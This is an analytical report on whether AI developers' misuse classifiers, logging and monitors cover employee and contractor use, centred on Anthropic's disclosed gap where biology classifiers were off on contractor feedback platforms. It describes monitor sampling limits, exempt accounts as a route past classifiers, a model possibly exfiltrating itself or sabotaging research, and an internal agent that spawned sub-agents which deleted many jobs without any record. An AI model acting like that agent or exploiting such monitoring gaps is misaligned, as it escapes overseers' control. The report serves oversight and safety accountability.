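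Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the developer would have to test the agent before giving it to staff if the agent was a substantial advance in capability. If the tests confirmed that it was High in biology, the developer would need security controls but could put off safeguards against misuse until external deployment, which might never happen because no release is planned.

The table gives the wording for Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also have frameworks, which may treat staff use differently. Their absence from the table does not mean that their frameworks do not cover staff use.

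| Company and document | Operative wording | Trigger | What follows for staff use | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy version 2.2 | "internal users (i.e., our employees)" | Baseline for every model; stricter level when Anthropic cannot rule out significant help with weapons | Access controls and monitoring at the stricter level | 14 May 2025 |
| Anthropic, policy version 3.0 | "internally deployed models" | Significant risks beyond those of public models, including from weapons | Coverage in a risk report | 24 February 2026 |
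| Anthropic, policy version 3.4 | "internally deployed models" | Significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research | Coverage in a risk report | 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI, framework version 2 | "before external deployment" | High in biology and chemistry | Security controls; misuse safeguards can wait for release | 15 April 2025 |
| OpenAI, framework version 2 | "for large-scale internal deployment" | High in cybersecurity | Safeguards against a misaligned model | 15 April 2025 |
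| OpenAI, framework version 2 | "malicious actors (either internal or external)" | Critical in any tracked subject | Safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release | 15 April 2025 |
| OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk* | "test alignment, closely monitor behavior" | Move from research to staff use | Review before staff use | 18 November 2026 |

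## How developers answered a survey on safeguards for staff

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) contains the most direct evidence for comparing developers on staff use. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, surveys developers for the Index, and three of the survey questions concern internal deployment. In the July 2026 edition, only one company, probably the Chinese developer Z.ai, ticked the box for protections against misuse. OpenAI wrote its own answer. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta returned the survey but appear to have left that question blank.

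### Who answered, and in what form

The institute emailed the 2026 survey on 20 April. Of the nine companies it was assessing, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered both surveys in 2025.

Those earlier surveys included the same three questions. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute published answers from OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Cumming (2025) announced the next edition on 2 December 2025 in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. That edition covered eight companies, and five answered: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai.

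Most of the 34 questions in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey are multiple choice, some with a box for comments. Companies may skip any question, and the institute publishes their answers in full. A panel of outside experts uses the answers when it grades the companies, so the companies have a reason to present themselves well. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume official reports are truthful.

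The 2026 survey's questions are about "broad" internal deployment, defined as many teams having access for normal use. Development access, where only the teams building or testing a model can use it, is a separate category. A company could therefore answer truthfully about its safeguards for broad use while a few hundred researchers with development access worked without any of them.

### Whether outside tests came before staff use

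The survey asks whether outside safety tests finished before or after broad internal deployment. In 2026 OpenAI answered "after" and Meta answered "before". Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave no timing, and Z.ai had not commissioned any outside tests before release. Elsewhere in the Index, the Future of Life Institute writes that only OpenAI disclosed the order, but Meta also disclosed it in its survey answer.

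OpenAI's answer had not changed since the December 2025 edition, in which xAI probably answered "before" and Z.ai probably chose a middle option. That option says that three kinds of outside test came first: cyber-offence, scheming (secretly pursuing other goals) and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it).

The Index concludes from OpenAI's answer that the period of internal use went "largely unassessed", and recommends that the company evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad use. The recommendation is sensible, but the answer doesn't fully support the conclusion. OpenAI was asked only about outside tests and when they ended. Its own staff may have tested the model earlier, and outside testers may have started before broad use, since OpenAI gave them early versions of GPT-5.5 as well as the final candidates. The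 answer does show that many employees were using the model before the outside testers had finished.

Even an answer of "before" is weak evidence about safeguards. It means that outsiders had examined the model by the time most staff got it, but the company could still have given staff the model with no misuse classifier running. The question is also about the company's most capable publicly deployed model, so a developer could answer it without considering an internal-only model.

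### What risk management staff use requires

Companies could answer that they have no formal requirements for broad internal deployment, that their formal requirements are less strict than those for release, that the requirements are the same for certain risks, or that they make the same effort in both cases. They could also write their own answer.

xAI reported no formal requirements in July 2025 and probably did so again in December. Zhipu AI chose the less strict formal requirements in July 2025. As Z.ai, it probably switched to "the same risk management effort" in December and back to less strict requirements in 2026. OpenAI wrote its own answer each time.

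Both intermediate options list situational awareness, scheming and cyber-offence as risks they cover, and the less strict one adds AI research and development. Neither mentions biological or chemical weapons, so a company that chose either option has made no statement about an employee who asks for help with a virus. Only the option of equal effort for internal and external deployment is broad enough to cover that employee.

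### Which safeguards companies require

The safeguards question offers five measures, and companies can tick as many as apply:

- **Misuse mitigations at inference**, meaning protections that operate while the model is running, including for cyber and biological risks.
- **Restricted helpful-only access**, which staff get for a limited time after applying with a legitimate research need.
- **Logging** of all inputs and outputs from internal use, kept for at least 30 days.
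- **Review of all internal interactions** for abnormal activity, including harmful use and unexpected attempts by a model to act in the real world.
- **Live intervention**, in which a monitor automatically edits suspicious outputs or has the model generate them again.

A company can also report a written plan to start logging at some capability threshold, tick "none of the above", or describe something else.

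| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not a respondent | Own words: the safeguards depend on circumstances | Apparently blank |
| Google DeepMind | Not a respondent | Apparently blank | Apparently blank |
| Meta | Not a respondent | Not a respondent | Apparently blank |
| OpenAI | Pointed to its rule for Critical models | Pointed to its rule for Critical models | Pointed to its answer on cyber capability and agent monitoring |
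| xAI | Logging | Probably misuse mitigations and restricted helpful-only access | Did not reply |
| Z.ai | All five | Probably restricted helpful-only access and logging | Probably everything except restricted helpful-only access |

The December attributions to xAI and Z.ai are based on the order of the answers in the survey table. Z.ai is the most likely source of the four ticks for 2026 because they closely match its July 2025 answer and the Future of Life Institute credits the company with some "internal-deployment threat mitigation".

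If these attributions are right, the companies' answers changed a lot between surveys. Z.ai reported five safeguards, then two, then four within a year. In December, xAI no longer ticked logging but ticked two measures it had not ticked five months earlier. Practices can change that quickly, but it is at least as likely that different employees filled in the survey or read the options differently. Neither company explained the changes, so an outsider cannot tell whether Z.ai stopped screening its staff's requests for misuse in late 2025 or left the box unticked by mistake.

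### OpenAI's reference to another answer

In all three editions of the survey, OpenAI answered the question about which safeguards it requires for staff use with "See answer to Q24, above," referring to its answer about risk management.

The institute asked OpenAI what it required for the frontier models its own staff were using. In its 2025 answer, OpenAI restated its rule that Critical models need additional safeguards during development and added that it had no such models, so the rule applied to none of the models the institute had asked about.

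OpenAI may have had safeguards for staff, since it could have ticked "none of the above" and did not. But its reply does not show whether it logged or screened any requests.

OpenAI changed its risk management answer in 2026 but kept the cross-reference to it. The company wrote that internal deployment becomes a concern when models reach High capability in cybersecurity, "not because of misuse" but because such a model might copy itself out of the company's systems or sabotage research. OpenAI already treated GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity, so this time the answer applied to a model in use.

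OpenAI also said it runs a monitor, built on one of its strongest reasoning models, that reads the full history of internal coding-agent sessions, including the agent's reasoning and tool use. The monitor alerts the company to actions that may conflict with what the user wanted or break internal security or compliance rules. Alerts about rule-breaking could also expose a malicious employee.

That is far more informative than the 2025 answer, but it addresses only part of one of the survey's five measures. The monitor reviews coding agents, whereas the survey question covers all internal interactions. OpenAI did not say how long it keeps logs, who may use helpful-only models, or whether anything blocks a dangerous biology question that an employee types into a chat window. It also wrote that it was "accelerating work" on safeguards for internal deployment, which suggests it considered them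 unfinished.

### Anthropic's answer that it depends

Anthropic did not tick any boxes in December 2025 either. In its reply, which the Future of Life Institute published, Anthropic described a "nuanced rigorous approach" and wrote that "each of these depends on product surface, classifier and harm type, and use case."

"Each of these" refers to the safeguards on the list. If a safeguard depends on the product surface (the app or tool someone uses to reach the model), it presumably runs on some surfaces and not others. The answer is therefore evidence against any claim that Anthropic's staff get uniform protection, though it does not show where the gaps are.

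Suppose a company has four product surfaces, three kinds of harm and three use cases (invented numbers), giving 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations. Anthropic's sentence would be true whether a classifier ran in 35 of them or only one. It could be true even with a gap as large as the contractor platforms on which Anthropic's biology filters were off. Anthropic also doesn't list the kind of user among the factors that matter, so its answer doesn't establish whether the same classifier would apply to an employee and a customer making the same request on the same surface.

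Still, a vague answer may be more honest than a ticked box. Anthropic has many products and exempts some users from some classifiers, so ticking "misuse mitigations" without comment could have suggested complete coverage. The survey provided a text box for such qualifications, and Anthropic could have used it better by naming the surfaces where classifiers screen staff and the work for which it turns them off.

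The 2026 Index also quotes this reply as Anthropic's survey answer, but the reply does not appear among the 2026 answers. The Future of Life Institute probably carried it over from December, which would date it to 2025.

### What the Index grades

The Index's indicator "Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions" covers only risks from misalignment, so it doesn't measure how well companies protect against misuse by staff. It is one of four indicators on existential safety. For the group as a whole, the panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI a D+, Google DeepMind a D and everyone else an F. Z.ai's F doesn't contradict its four ticks, because the group also covers a company's long-term strategy, its safety research and its support for outside researchers.

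Another indicator does cover dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, but the Future of Life Institute considers only external deployments for it because it says companies are not transparent enough about internal ones. A company's grade in the Index therefore does not measure its safeguards against misuse by employees.

### What a ticked box establishes

A tick shows that a company told the institute, in that edition, that it requires a certain measure for broad internal deployment. A tick is better evidence than silence because the company made the statement publicly and its employees can compare it with what they see at work.

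A requirement doesn't guarantee coverage, and the wording doesn't specify a mechanism. A filter is the natural reading, because elsewhere in the survey the institute takes "no inference-time mitigations" to mean that safety filters are off. However, a company that overlooked the words "including cyber & bio risks" could tick the box for a filter on cyberattacks alone.

The logging box has a stricter condition, since a company must keep all inputs and outputs for at least 30 days, but ticking it does not commit anyone to reading them. The review box comes closest to detecting staff misuse after the fact because it explicitly includes harmful use, but it does not specify what the reviewers look for or what happens to an employee they catch.

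An empty box is even weaker evidence than a ticked one. The options use the word "all", so a company that logs nearly everything cannot truthfully tick the logging option. A company that restricts helpful-only models to a small team but sets no end date would also have to leave the box for that restriction empty. In 2026 OpenAI ticked no boxes but described a monitor that runs across its standard coding agents.

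## Whether misuse classifiers run on staff traffic

In an appendix to its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that its automatic systems for spotting misuse such as bioweapons development are "deployed heavily but not universally on internal traffic". Some employee use of Claude therefore went unscreened, but Anthropic did not say what share, or which employees or tools were involved.

The sentence is easy to miss because it appears in a list of lesser measures against sabotage by a model. In the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, where most readers would look for it, Anthropic describes its classifiers without mentioning internal traffic.

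### Blocking, flagging and logging

A classifier only produces a judgement about an exchange. The company decides whether to block the answer before it reaches the user, flag the exchange for a person or another model to review, or log it to keep a record.

A company can block, flag or log a request without doing the other two. Suppose an employee asks how to make a virus spread more easily. If the company blocks the request but keeps no record, the employee gets no answer but can try another tool, and nobody learns of the attempt. If it only flags the request, the employee gets the answer and a reviewer may find out later. If it only logs the exchange, the record stays in storage until someone searches for it.

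Anthropic uses "classifier" for any model that detects violations of its usage policy, whether or not the response is then blocked. Its sentence about internal traffic is also ambiguous, because "monitoring systems" that "screen" for misuse could either block responses or flag them afterward. There is some reason to think Anthropic meant the blocking classifiers, because it explained in the same report that it had given less priority to after-the-fact monitoring for biological weapons, whose results were not "actionable enough to prioritize". That would leave the real-time classifiers as its main biology screen. This is an inference, however, and it would be worth checking with the company before relying on it.

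Flagging also depends on how much reviewers can read. In February 2026 Anthropic used a supervisor model to check its coding agent, Claude Code, for bad behaviour by the agent itself. The supervisor checked at least 10% of code edits and commands for more than 90% of employees, and raised about 10,000 alerts a week. A second model removed common false alarms, a third summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. A company that flagged misuse by staff would need a similar process, which could miss a subtle request.

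According to rud.is, by August Anthropic was running two offline monitors over internal traffic at various sampling rates. One covered every extended-thinking answer from common agent software. Anthropic labels that monitor "completion-only", which presumably means it checks the model's output and not the employee's prompt. That design is sensible for catching a misbehaving model but weaker for catching a misbehaving employee.

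Some arithmetic shows what sampling can and cannot do. Suppose a monitor reads a random 10% of exchanges and recognises every dangerous one it reads. It has a 10% chance of catching a single dangerous question. But Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of queries, over weeks or months, to make a biological weapon. For 24 queries, the chance that the monitor reads at least one is:

1 − 0.9²⁴ ≈ 0.92

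Even light sampling would probably expose a persistent employee, but on average the monitor would first read a dangerous exchange at about the tenth question, and by then the employee would have ten answers. A blocking classifier that worked equally well would have blocked all ten.

### What Anthropic had to show in May 2025

Anthropic published two reports on its AI Safety Level 3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4. One announced the protections. In the other, Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company argued that they met the deployment standard in version 2.2 of its policy. The standard had seven criteria:

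| Criterion | What Anthropic had to do |
|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Map the ways someone could catastrophically misuse the deployed system |
| Defence in depth | Build several layers, each able to catch attempts that got past the others |
| Red-teaming | Show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to consistently get dangerous help from "generally accessible systems" |
| Rapid remediation | Find and fix jailbreaks before they meaningfully increased anyone's ability to cause catastrophe |
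| Monitoring | Say in advance what evidence would show acceptable risk, and review performance regularly |
| Trusted users | Set criteria for sharing a version with reduced safeguards, and show that other controls gave equivalent assurance |
| Third-party environments | Document how the models met the other criteria on partners' platforms |

None of the criteria requires a classifier, but Anthropic chose classifiers as its main way of meeting the standard. In its report, Anthropic wrote only that they "are deployed for Claude Opus 4", without saying whose requests they screened. It mentioned employees mainly as people who might steal the model weights.

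Employees are also missing from Anthropic's public argument that the safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic considered seven ways someone might get sustained help with a weapon: using a publicly known jailbreak, finding a new one, buying one, abusing a trusted customer's exemption, stealing the weights, using a copy someone else had stolen, and asking questions that each look harmless. The list does not include an employee typing the question into an internal tool. Anthropic may have covered that case privately, because the published report is redacted and the details of its threat models are internal. Its February 2026 list has eight entries, one of them blacked out.

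The process Anthropic described for exempting trusted users from the classifiers was designed for outside organisations. It checked that an organisation was legitimate, had basic security and had complied with the usage policy in the past. Anthropic kept the right to turn the classifiers back on for anyone it exempted. Employees could go through a similar process, but Anthropic did not describe one.

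### Three readings of the promise to cover internal users

In Version 2.2, Anthropic promised safeguards for "internal users" as well as customers. The two reports did not specify how it kept that promise, which it could have done in at least three ways.

Later disclosures rule out the possibility that the classifiers ran on all staff traffic as they did on customer traffic, although the unqualified wording of the May 2025 reports is consistent with it. An internal-use flag left Anthropic's contractors without biology classifiers, which shows that the company had built a way to switch them off for at least some internal traffic. Anthropic's own teams used the same platforms, and The Next Web reported that 757 of the high-risk biology transcripts found there came from those teams. Most or all of these may have been legitimate tests, but no biology classifier was blocking them.

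Other controls may have taken the classifiers' place. This explanation fits the policy best, since Anthropic had said that internal use would require access controls and monitoring. If so, Anthropic could run classifiers on most staff traffic as an extra precaution and turn them off for a team without breaking its policy.

**If employees counted as trusted users**, Anthropic would have had to meet the trusted-user criterion for them. This reading is more demanding than the second because it requires comparing the safeguard with whatever replaced it. It would also be hard to reconcile with the internal-use flag, which switched off logging as well as blocking.

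Anthropic's list of exemptions does not show which of these readings is correct. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that a large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, that government users with security clearances could use its Claude Gov models without classifiers, and that other exemptions applied to "a few hundred total users". It did not mention employees, and it redacted part of the passage. Those few hundred users might have included a team of testers, but could not have included everyone working without a classifier, because tens of thousands of contractors were doing so at the time. The fact that the list leaves out employees is therefore poor evidence that classifiers screened them.

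Classifiers are most likely on for many ordinary internal tools and off for testing, research and some overlooked platforms. "Heavily but not universally" fits that mixture well, but it would also fit one in which a whole department had no biology screening.

### Cyber classifiers

Statements about biology classifiers can't be assumed to apply to cyber classifiers. At the end of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that its generally released models ship with real-time classifiers that block malware development and the writing of offensive exploits. External cyber evaluators and some early-access partners get models with those safeguards reduced. Anthropic did not say which arrangement applies to its employees.

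The developer is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker mitigations. Those mitigations restrain the model, not its user, so the controls do not show whether misuse classifiers run on staff traffic. An employee with permission to run an agent under weaker protections could presumably still do so.

Anthropic also uses either sandboxing or what it calls auto-mode classifiers on its most autonomous internal agents. It could therefore truthfully say that classifiers run on staff traffic even if none of them were designed to detect people with a harmful purpose.

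Exempting staff from cyber classifiers makes more sense than exempting them from biology classifiers. Anthropic's employees have good reasons to ask for attacks on software. They have pre-release models try to break out of the company's own sandboxes to find weaknesses, and in spring 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. A cyber classifier tuned for the public could interrupt many of them every day. Hardly any of that work requires help with pathogens, so a biology classifier could stay on for nearly all of these employees with little disruption.

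### What other developers have said

OpenAI's coding-agent monitor flags sessions for review, but OpenAI did not commit to a biology classifier for staff in either its 2026 survey answer or its 2025 framework. Z.ai and xAI probably ticked the survey box for misuse mitigations, which does not specify a classifier or an interface. Google DeepMind and Meta apparently left that question blank, but either may have described its practice elsewhere, such as in a model card or safety framework.

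| Company and date | Safeguard | Looks for | Action | Stated coverage of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Bioweapons screening | Misuse | Possibly blocks | "heavily but not universally" |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Claude Code supervisor | Bad conduct by the model | Flags | At least 10% of edits and commands, for over 90% of employees |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Cyber classifiers on released models | Misuse | Block | Not stated |
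| OpenAI, July 2026 | Coding-agent monitor | Agents' conduct and breaches of internal rules | Flags | Standard internal coding agents |
| xAI, December 2025 (probable) | "Misuse mitigations" | Misuse | Not stated | Required for broad internal use |
| Z.ai, July 2026 (probable) | "Misuse mitigations" | Misuse | Not stated | Required for broad internal use |

### The case for exempting some staff

The best argument for exemptions is that safety testing can give dangerously wrong results without them. The Virology Capabilities Test, a multiple-choice exam on practical virology, is one of the tests Anthropic uses to judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon. In May 2025 Anthropic found that its classifiers blocked the question or the answer in 72.3% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 later scored 48.3% on the test, compared with 22.1% for human experts. If a tester had left the classifiers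 on, they had blocked at the same rate, and each blocked question had counted as wrong, the model's score would have been roughly:

(1 − 0.723) × 0.483 ≈ 13%

If classifiers had been running during the test, a model that does more than twice as well as the experts would have appeared to do much worse. Anthropic needs to know how well the model actually performs because someone who stole the weights, or a user with a very good jailbreak, would not be blocked by a classifier.

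Building the classifiers also requires exemptions. Anthropic uses helpful-only models to produce training data for the classifiers and to play users who know dangerous subjects, and a classifier that blocked the models' answers would prevent both uses. The helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 refused almost nothing, even when instructed to refuse.

A company could also argue that classifiers add little protection against misuse by its own staff. It knows who its employees are, manages their laptops and can dismiss or report them. Employees who can load the weights on a research machine can avoid the classifiers anyway.

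These are good reasons for exempting particular people, but not the whole workforce. Anthropic says it does not generally use its helpful-only models for coding in Claude Code or for ordinary advice. The point about weights applies only to staff who can access them. The extra computation is no longer much of a reason to exempt everyone else, since Anthropic's researchers have reduced it to about 1%.

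The exemptions create a risk because someone who takes over an exempt account gets undegraded answers without needing a jailbreak. By comparison, in an earlier public challenge against classifiers for chemical weapons, 339 people got past them on the first of eight questions, but only four answered all eight, and those four needed about 50 hours on average. Anthropic treats a classifier outage that lets harmful answers through as worse than a period when a universal jailbreak is available, and the same reasoning applies when an attacker gains exempt access. thezvi writes that if someone claimed to have got around the classifiers, there would be a good chance that they had found a way to avoid them altogether. In May 2025 Anthropic called the abuse of a trusted user's exemption "overall unlikely", and in February 2026 it added "though not implausible".

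A company can have good reasons for an exemption and still disclose it. Anthropic used to exempt whole organisations, but since November 2025 it has required large customers to justify exemptions person by person. It also publishes rough totals of customer exemptions. It could require the same justification for its own staff and report how many employees are exempt from each classifier, for what kinds of work, and whether it logs and reviews their requests.

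The main objection to disclosure is that attackers could use a list of exempt employees to choose whose accounts to steal, and Anthropic cites public safety when it redacts details about exemptions. This justifies keeping names and access routes secret, but not withholding a total, because Anthropic has already said publicly that a single life sciences company may hold up to 10,000 exemptions.

Anthropic also has a method that would help it produce the figures. It regularly sends identical test prompts to its models on Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own platform, and checks that the classifiers block the same content on each. If it added its internal tools to that test, it would learn which of them have no working classifier, including any it has overlooked.

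## Anthropic's contractor traffic without biological classifiers

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers blocked nothing on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and had around 133 million exchanges with the models. This is the best-documented case of a safeguard failing to cover people who work for a developer.

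Anthropic disclosed the gap in section 4.5.8 of its 14 August 2026 risk report. The Next Web gives the fullest account of that section, and rud.is and thezvi report the same main figures. Anthropic introduced these real-time classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, so the contractors' traffic had gone unscreened for as long as the safeguard had existed.

### Who was on the platforms

Developers train their models using feedback from people who write prompts, then compare and rate the answers. Anthropic uses outside vendors for this work. A contractor who only rates a fixed set of answers has little chance to ask for anything dangerous, but the vast majority of the 50,000 contractors could hold open-ended conversations, much as a customer can.

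Their average use was:

133,000,000 ÷ 50,000 = 2,660 exchanges per person

That is about 240 a month. Some contractors probably worked full time and others for an afternoon, so few were close to the average. Still, the average is far more than the dozens of queries that Anthropic thinks a non-expert would need to make a biological weapon.

The vendors, not Anthropic, vetted these contractors. According to the report, as quoted by The Next Web, many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is Anthropic's threat model for known chemical and biological weapons, and it covers individuals or small groups with limited resources. In a footnote, Anthropic adds that before April 2026 a threat actor could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

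Models with trained refusals would still have declined some of the contractors' dangerous requests. But red-teamers are paid to get past refusals, and these platforms had no classifier to block the answer when they succeeded.

### One setting for blocking and logging

Anthropic had a setting, meant only for internal use, that switched off the classifiers' blocking. The contractors' traffic carried this setting by mistake.

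The same setting switched off the record of which exchanges the classifiers had flagged, so traffic that should have raised a flag "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Anthropic kept transcripts of the conversations and later searched them, but until then reviewers had nothing to indicate which of the 133 million exchanges to read.

It isn't clear whether the classifiers were off or were running with their results discarded. The Next Web writes that they did not run, but also that the setting removed their blocking and logging. The distinction makes no difference to a contractor with a harmful purpose, but it matters when judging a company's statement. "Our classifiers run on internal traffic" would be literally true even if the classifiers neither blocked nor recorded anything.

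*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an unsigned engineering commentary on the disclosure, argues that blocking and logging should never share a control, because people sometimes have good reasons to switch off blocking and logging should continue when they do. It also recommends regularly testing safeguards with requests they should catch, and assuming a safeguard has broken if it misses one.

Either practice would probably have shortened the gap. With separate controls, the red-teamers' conversations would have produced flags early, and a reviewer would have had reason to ask why nothing had blocked the answers. One test prompt sent through a feedback platform could have exposed the problem on the first day. Anthropic already checks its cloud platforms this way.

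### What Anthropic found when it looked back

Anthropic prompted another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to look for harmful biological content and ran it on every message people sent during the affected period. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, or about one for every 111,000 exchanges.

Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, accounted for 757 of the 1,197. Of the remaining 440, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming exercises and 62 did not.

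| Who produced the transcripts | Flagged as high risk | Read by staff, according to The Next Web |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None mentioned |
| Red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Others | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the transcripts they read, but a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to rud.is, the reasoning is that someone would need repeated help over weeks to get meaningfully closer to a biological weapon.

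Anthropic's conclusion is probably right. Very few people want to make such a weapon, and the search found only 62 high-risk transcripts in eleven months that didn't come from red-teaming or Anthropic's own teams. However, the review is much better evidence about those 62 than about the other 1,135.

### What the review could have missed

The red-teaming transcripts are the biggest weakness. Anthropic itself named red-teaming as a role that a threat actor could have used, and dangerous questions from a red-teamer look like ordinary work. Yet staff read only 30 of the 378. If exactly one of the 378 had been real misuse, the chance that a random sample of 30 missed it would be:

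348 ÷ 378 ≈ 92%

If there had been ten cases, the chance of missing all of them would still be:

(348 ÷ 378) × (347 ÷ 377) × … × (339 ÷ 369) ≈ 43%

Both figures depend on a reader recognising misuse on sight, which is hard when the contractor was assigned to imitate an attacker. Comparing each transcript with the vendor's instructions to that contractor would be a better test. A company of Anthropic's size could also have read the remaining 348 without much effort.

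Anthropic appears to have set aside the 757 transcripts from its own teams because of who wrote them, without staff reading them. Excluding them makes sense when looking for misuse by contractors, but they are the most relevant transcripts in the review for detecting misuse by employees. The finding of no clearly concerning misuse therefore can't be extended to employees.

Sonnet 5 may also have missed some dangerous conversations, and neither The Next Web nor rud.is gives its error rate. If it read only what people typed, it could have missed an innocent-looking question that got a dangerous answer. It could also have missed a project that someone had split into harmless-looking questions across many conversations. Anthropic looks for that pattern in customers' accounts, but it is unclear whether the company grouped the contractors' transcripts by person.

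This also weakens the argument from short conversations, since a contractor with thousands of exchanges could have had many short ones. thezvi also objects that someone trying to build a weapon may be stuck on one step, and a single good answer could get them past it. He still accepts Anthropic's overall rating of biological risk as reasonable for now.

Outside review has not settled any of this, because *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers a different part of the August report.

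### The corrected February rating

The gap had existed for about nine months when Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026. In that report, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "Very low but not negligible". It now says the risk at that time was low.

Anthropic described its February report as an assessment of its "activities as a whole" and wrote that it had considered all its models, including those it ran only internally. The problem, however, was in one of the ways people accessed those models. Anthropic has since acknowledged that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

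In February, Anthropic listed "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions" among its protections. At that time, tens of thousands of contractors were exempt in practice, and Anthropic had not vetted them. The description may have been accurate for the exemptions Anthropic knew it had granted, but an outside reader could not tell that there were others.

The size of this correction is hard to judge because Anthropic's ratings are words, and thezvi doubts that a strict definition separates "very low" from "low" or "medium". In February, Anthropic had summed up the risk in all four of its categories as low, and it relied on that summary when it judged that continuing to develop AI was worthwhile. Changing one rating from very low to low does not by itself undermine that judgement.

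The misalignment rating also rose from very low to low in August, but this was a separate change. Anthropic attributed it to incidents in cybersecurity tests, and it applies to the current risk. The weapons correction resulted from the classifier gap and applies to a past date.

Anthropic closed the gap in April and disclosed it in August. By then, the February rating had been in place for nearly six months. Anthropic's policy allows this delay because it generally leaves such corrections to a later risk report.

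Anthropic also wrote that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". thezvi considers this the right worry. Even if nobody misused the platforms, the company had believed for eleven months that a major safeguard was working where it was not. That is a reason to be less confident in its other statements about coverage, including those made in good faith.

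### Contractors with an unauthorised API key

In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip of another failure on the same platforms. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors had obtained an API key, a credential for sending requests to models, and used it to access models outside their assigned work.

The access lasted several weeks. For roughly two of them, it included Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, again without biology classifiers. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the access the same day. Nobody took model weights, reached customer data or breached the company's core networks.

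thezvi reports that Anthropic checked the logs and judged the risk to be low. He agrees that the contractors are unlikely to have been working on biological weapons and would worry more about distillation.

Unlike the contractors in the larger case, who were mostly doing their assigned work, these few had gone outside theirs. A classifier is supposed to help in this situation because it can still block a dangerous answer after access controls have failed, but here both protections were missing. Anthropic's 90-minute response was good, but that time is counted from when it found out. By then the access had been open for weeks, and an outsider had reported it.

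Both problems ended in April 2026. Investigating one may have led Anthropic to the other, though The Next Web does not connect them.

### How much staff traffic was exempt

Anthropic applied the setting to contractors by mistake, but the setting itself was deliberate, so the company meant to exempt some of its own traffic from the classifiers.

The setting presumably had the same effect on records wherever Anthropic used it. If so, when some employees asked dangerous biology questions, the classifiers neither blocked the answers nor left a flag for review. That would be a more serious gap than missing classifiers alone, because Anthropic's policy for most of this period relied partly on monitoring to protect internal use, and discarding flags removes a useful part of that monitoring. Anthropic may have monitored this traffic in other ways.

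None of this establishes how much staff traffic was exempt. The setting could have applied to a few test programs or to most of the tools employees use. Its purpose is also slightly uncertain. The Next Web and thezvi both say it was for "internal use", while *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* says it was for internal testing, which would be narrower. "Internal use" is better supported, because The Next Web and thezvi follow Anthropic's text more closely.

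In February, Anthropic stated that its misuse screening was "deployed heavily but not universally on internal traffic", which suggests that most internal traffic was screened. But Anthropic wrote this before it had accounted for the feedback platforms. If it counted contractors' traffic as internal, it overestimated its coverage.

The figures from the contractor case also don't show how much of employees' use the safeguards cover. The 133 million exchanges came from platforms that Anthropic ran for contractors, so it would be wrong to cite them as unscreened use by employees. The 757 transcripts from Anthropic's own teams come from the same platforms and include only what Sonnet 5 flagged. To work out coverage for staff, an outsider would need to know how many requests employees sent across all their tools and how many of those carried the setting.

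Another incident in the August report, involving a model's conduct and not misuse, confirms that some employees' use left no record. According to rud.is, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, one of which deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic noticed because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but cannot check, because it has no record of what the agent did. At the time of the report, Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring still did not cover every employee.

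Neither The Next Web nor rud.is reports whether Anthropic still uses the setting for its own staff, or whether it has separated the blocking from the records. Restoring the classifiers for contractors does not require changing either.

Anthropic says it published these failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps. In August 2026, The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The lack of such reports is weak evidence that other developers have no such gaps. Any developer that tests its models without classifiers needs a way to turn them off, and could mistakenly exempt traffic from the wrong people.

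## Whether usage policies bind employees and who reviews their use

Even if no classifier screens employees' requests, a developer can forbid dangerous ones and check whether staff obey. Developers do this for customers by publishing a usage policy and closing violators' accounts. Anthropic says it wants to prevent dangerous use inside the company too. But most of the monitoring that Anthropic and OpenAI have described targets misbehaving models, and an employee could do harm with a model that follows instructions.

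### Whom a usage policy addresses

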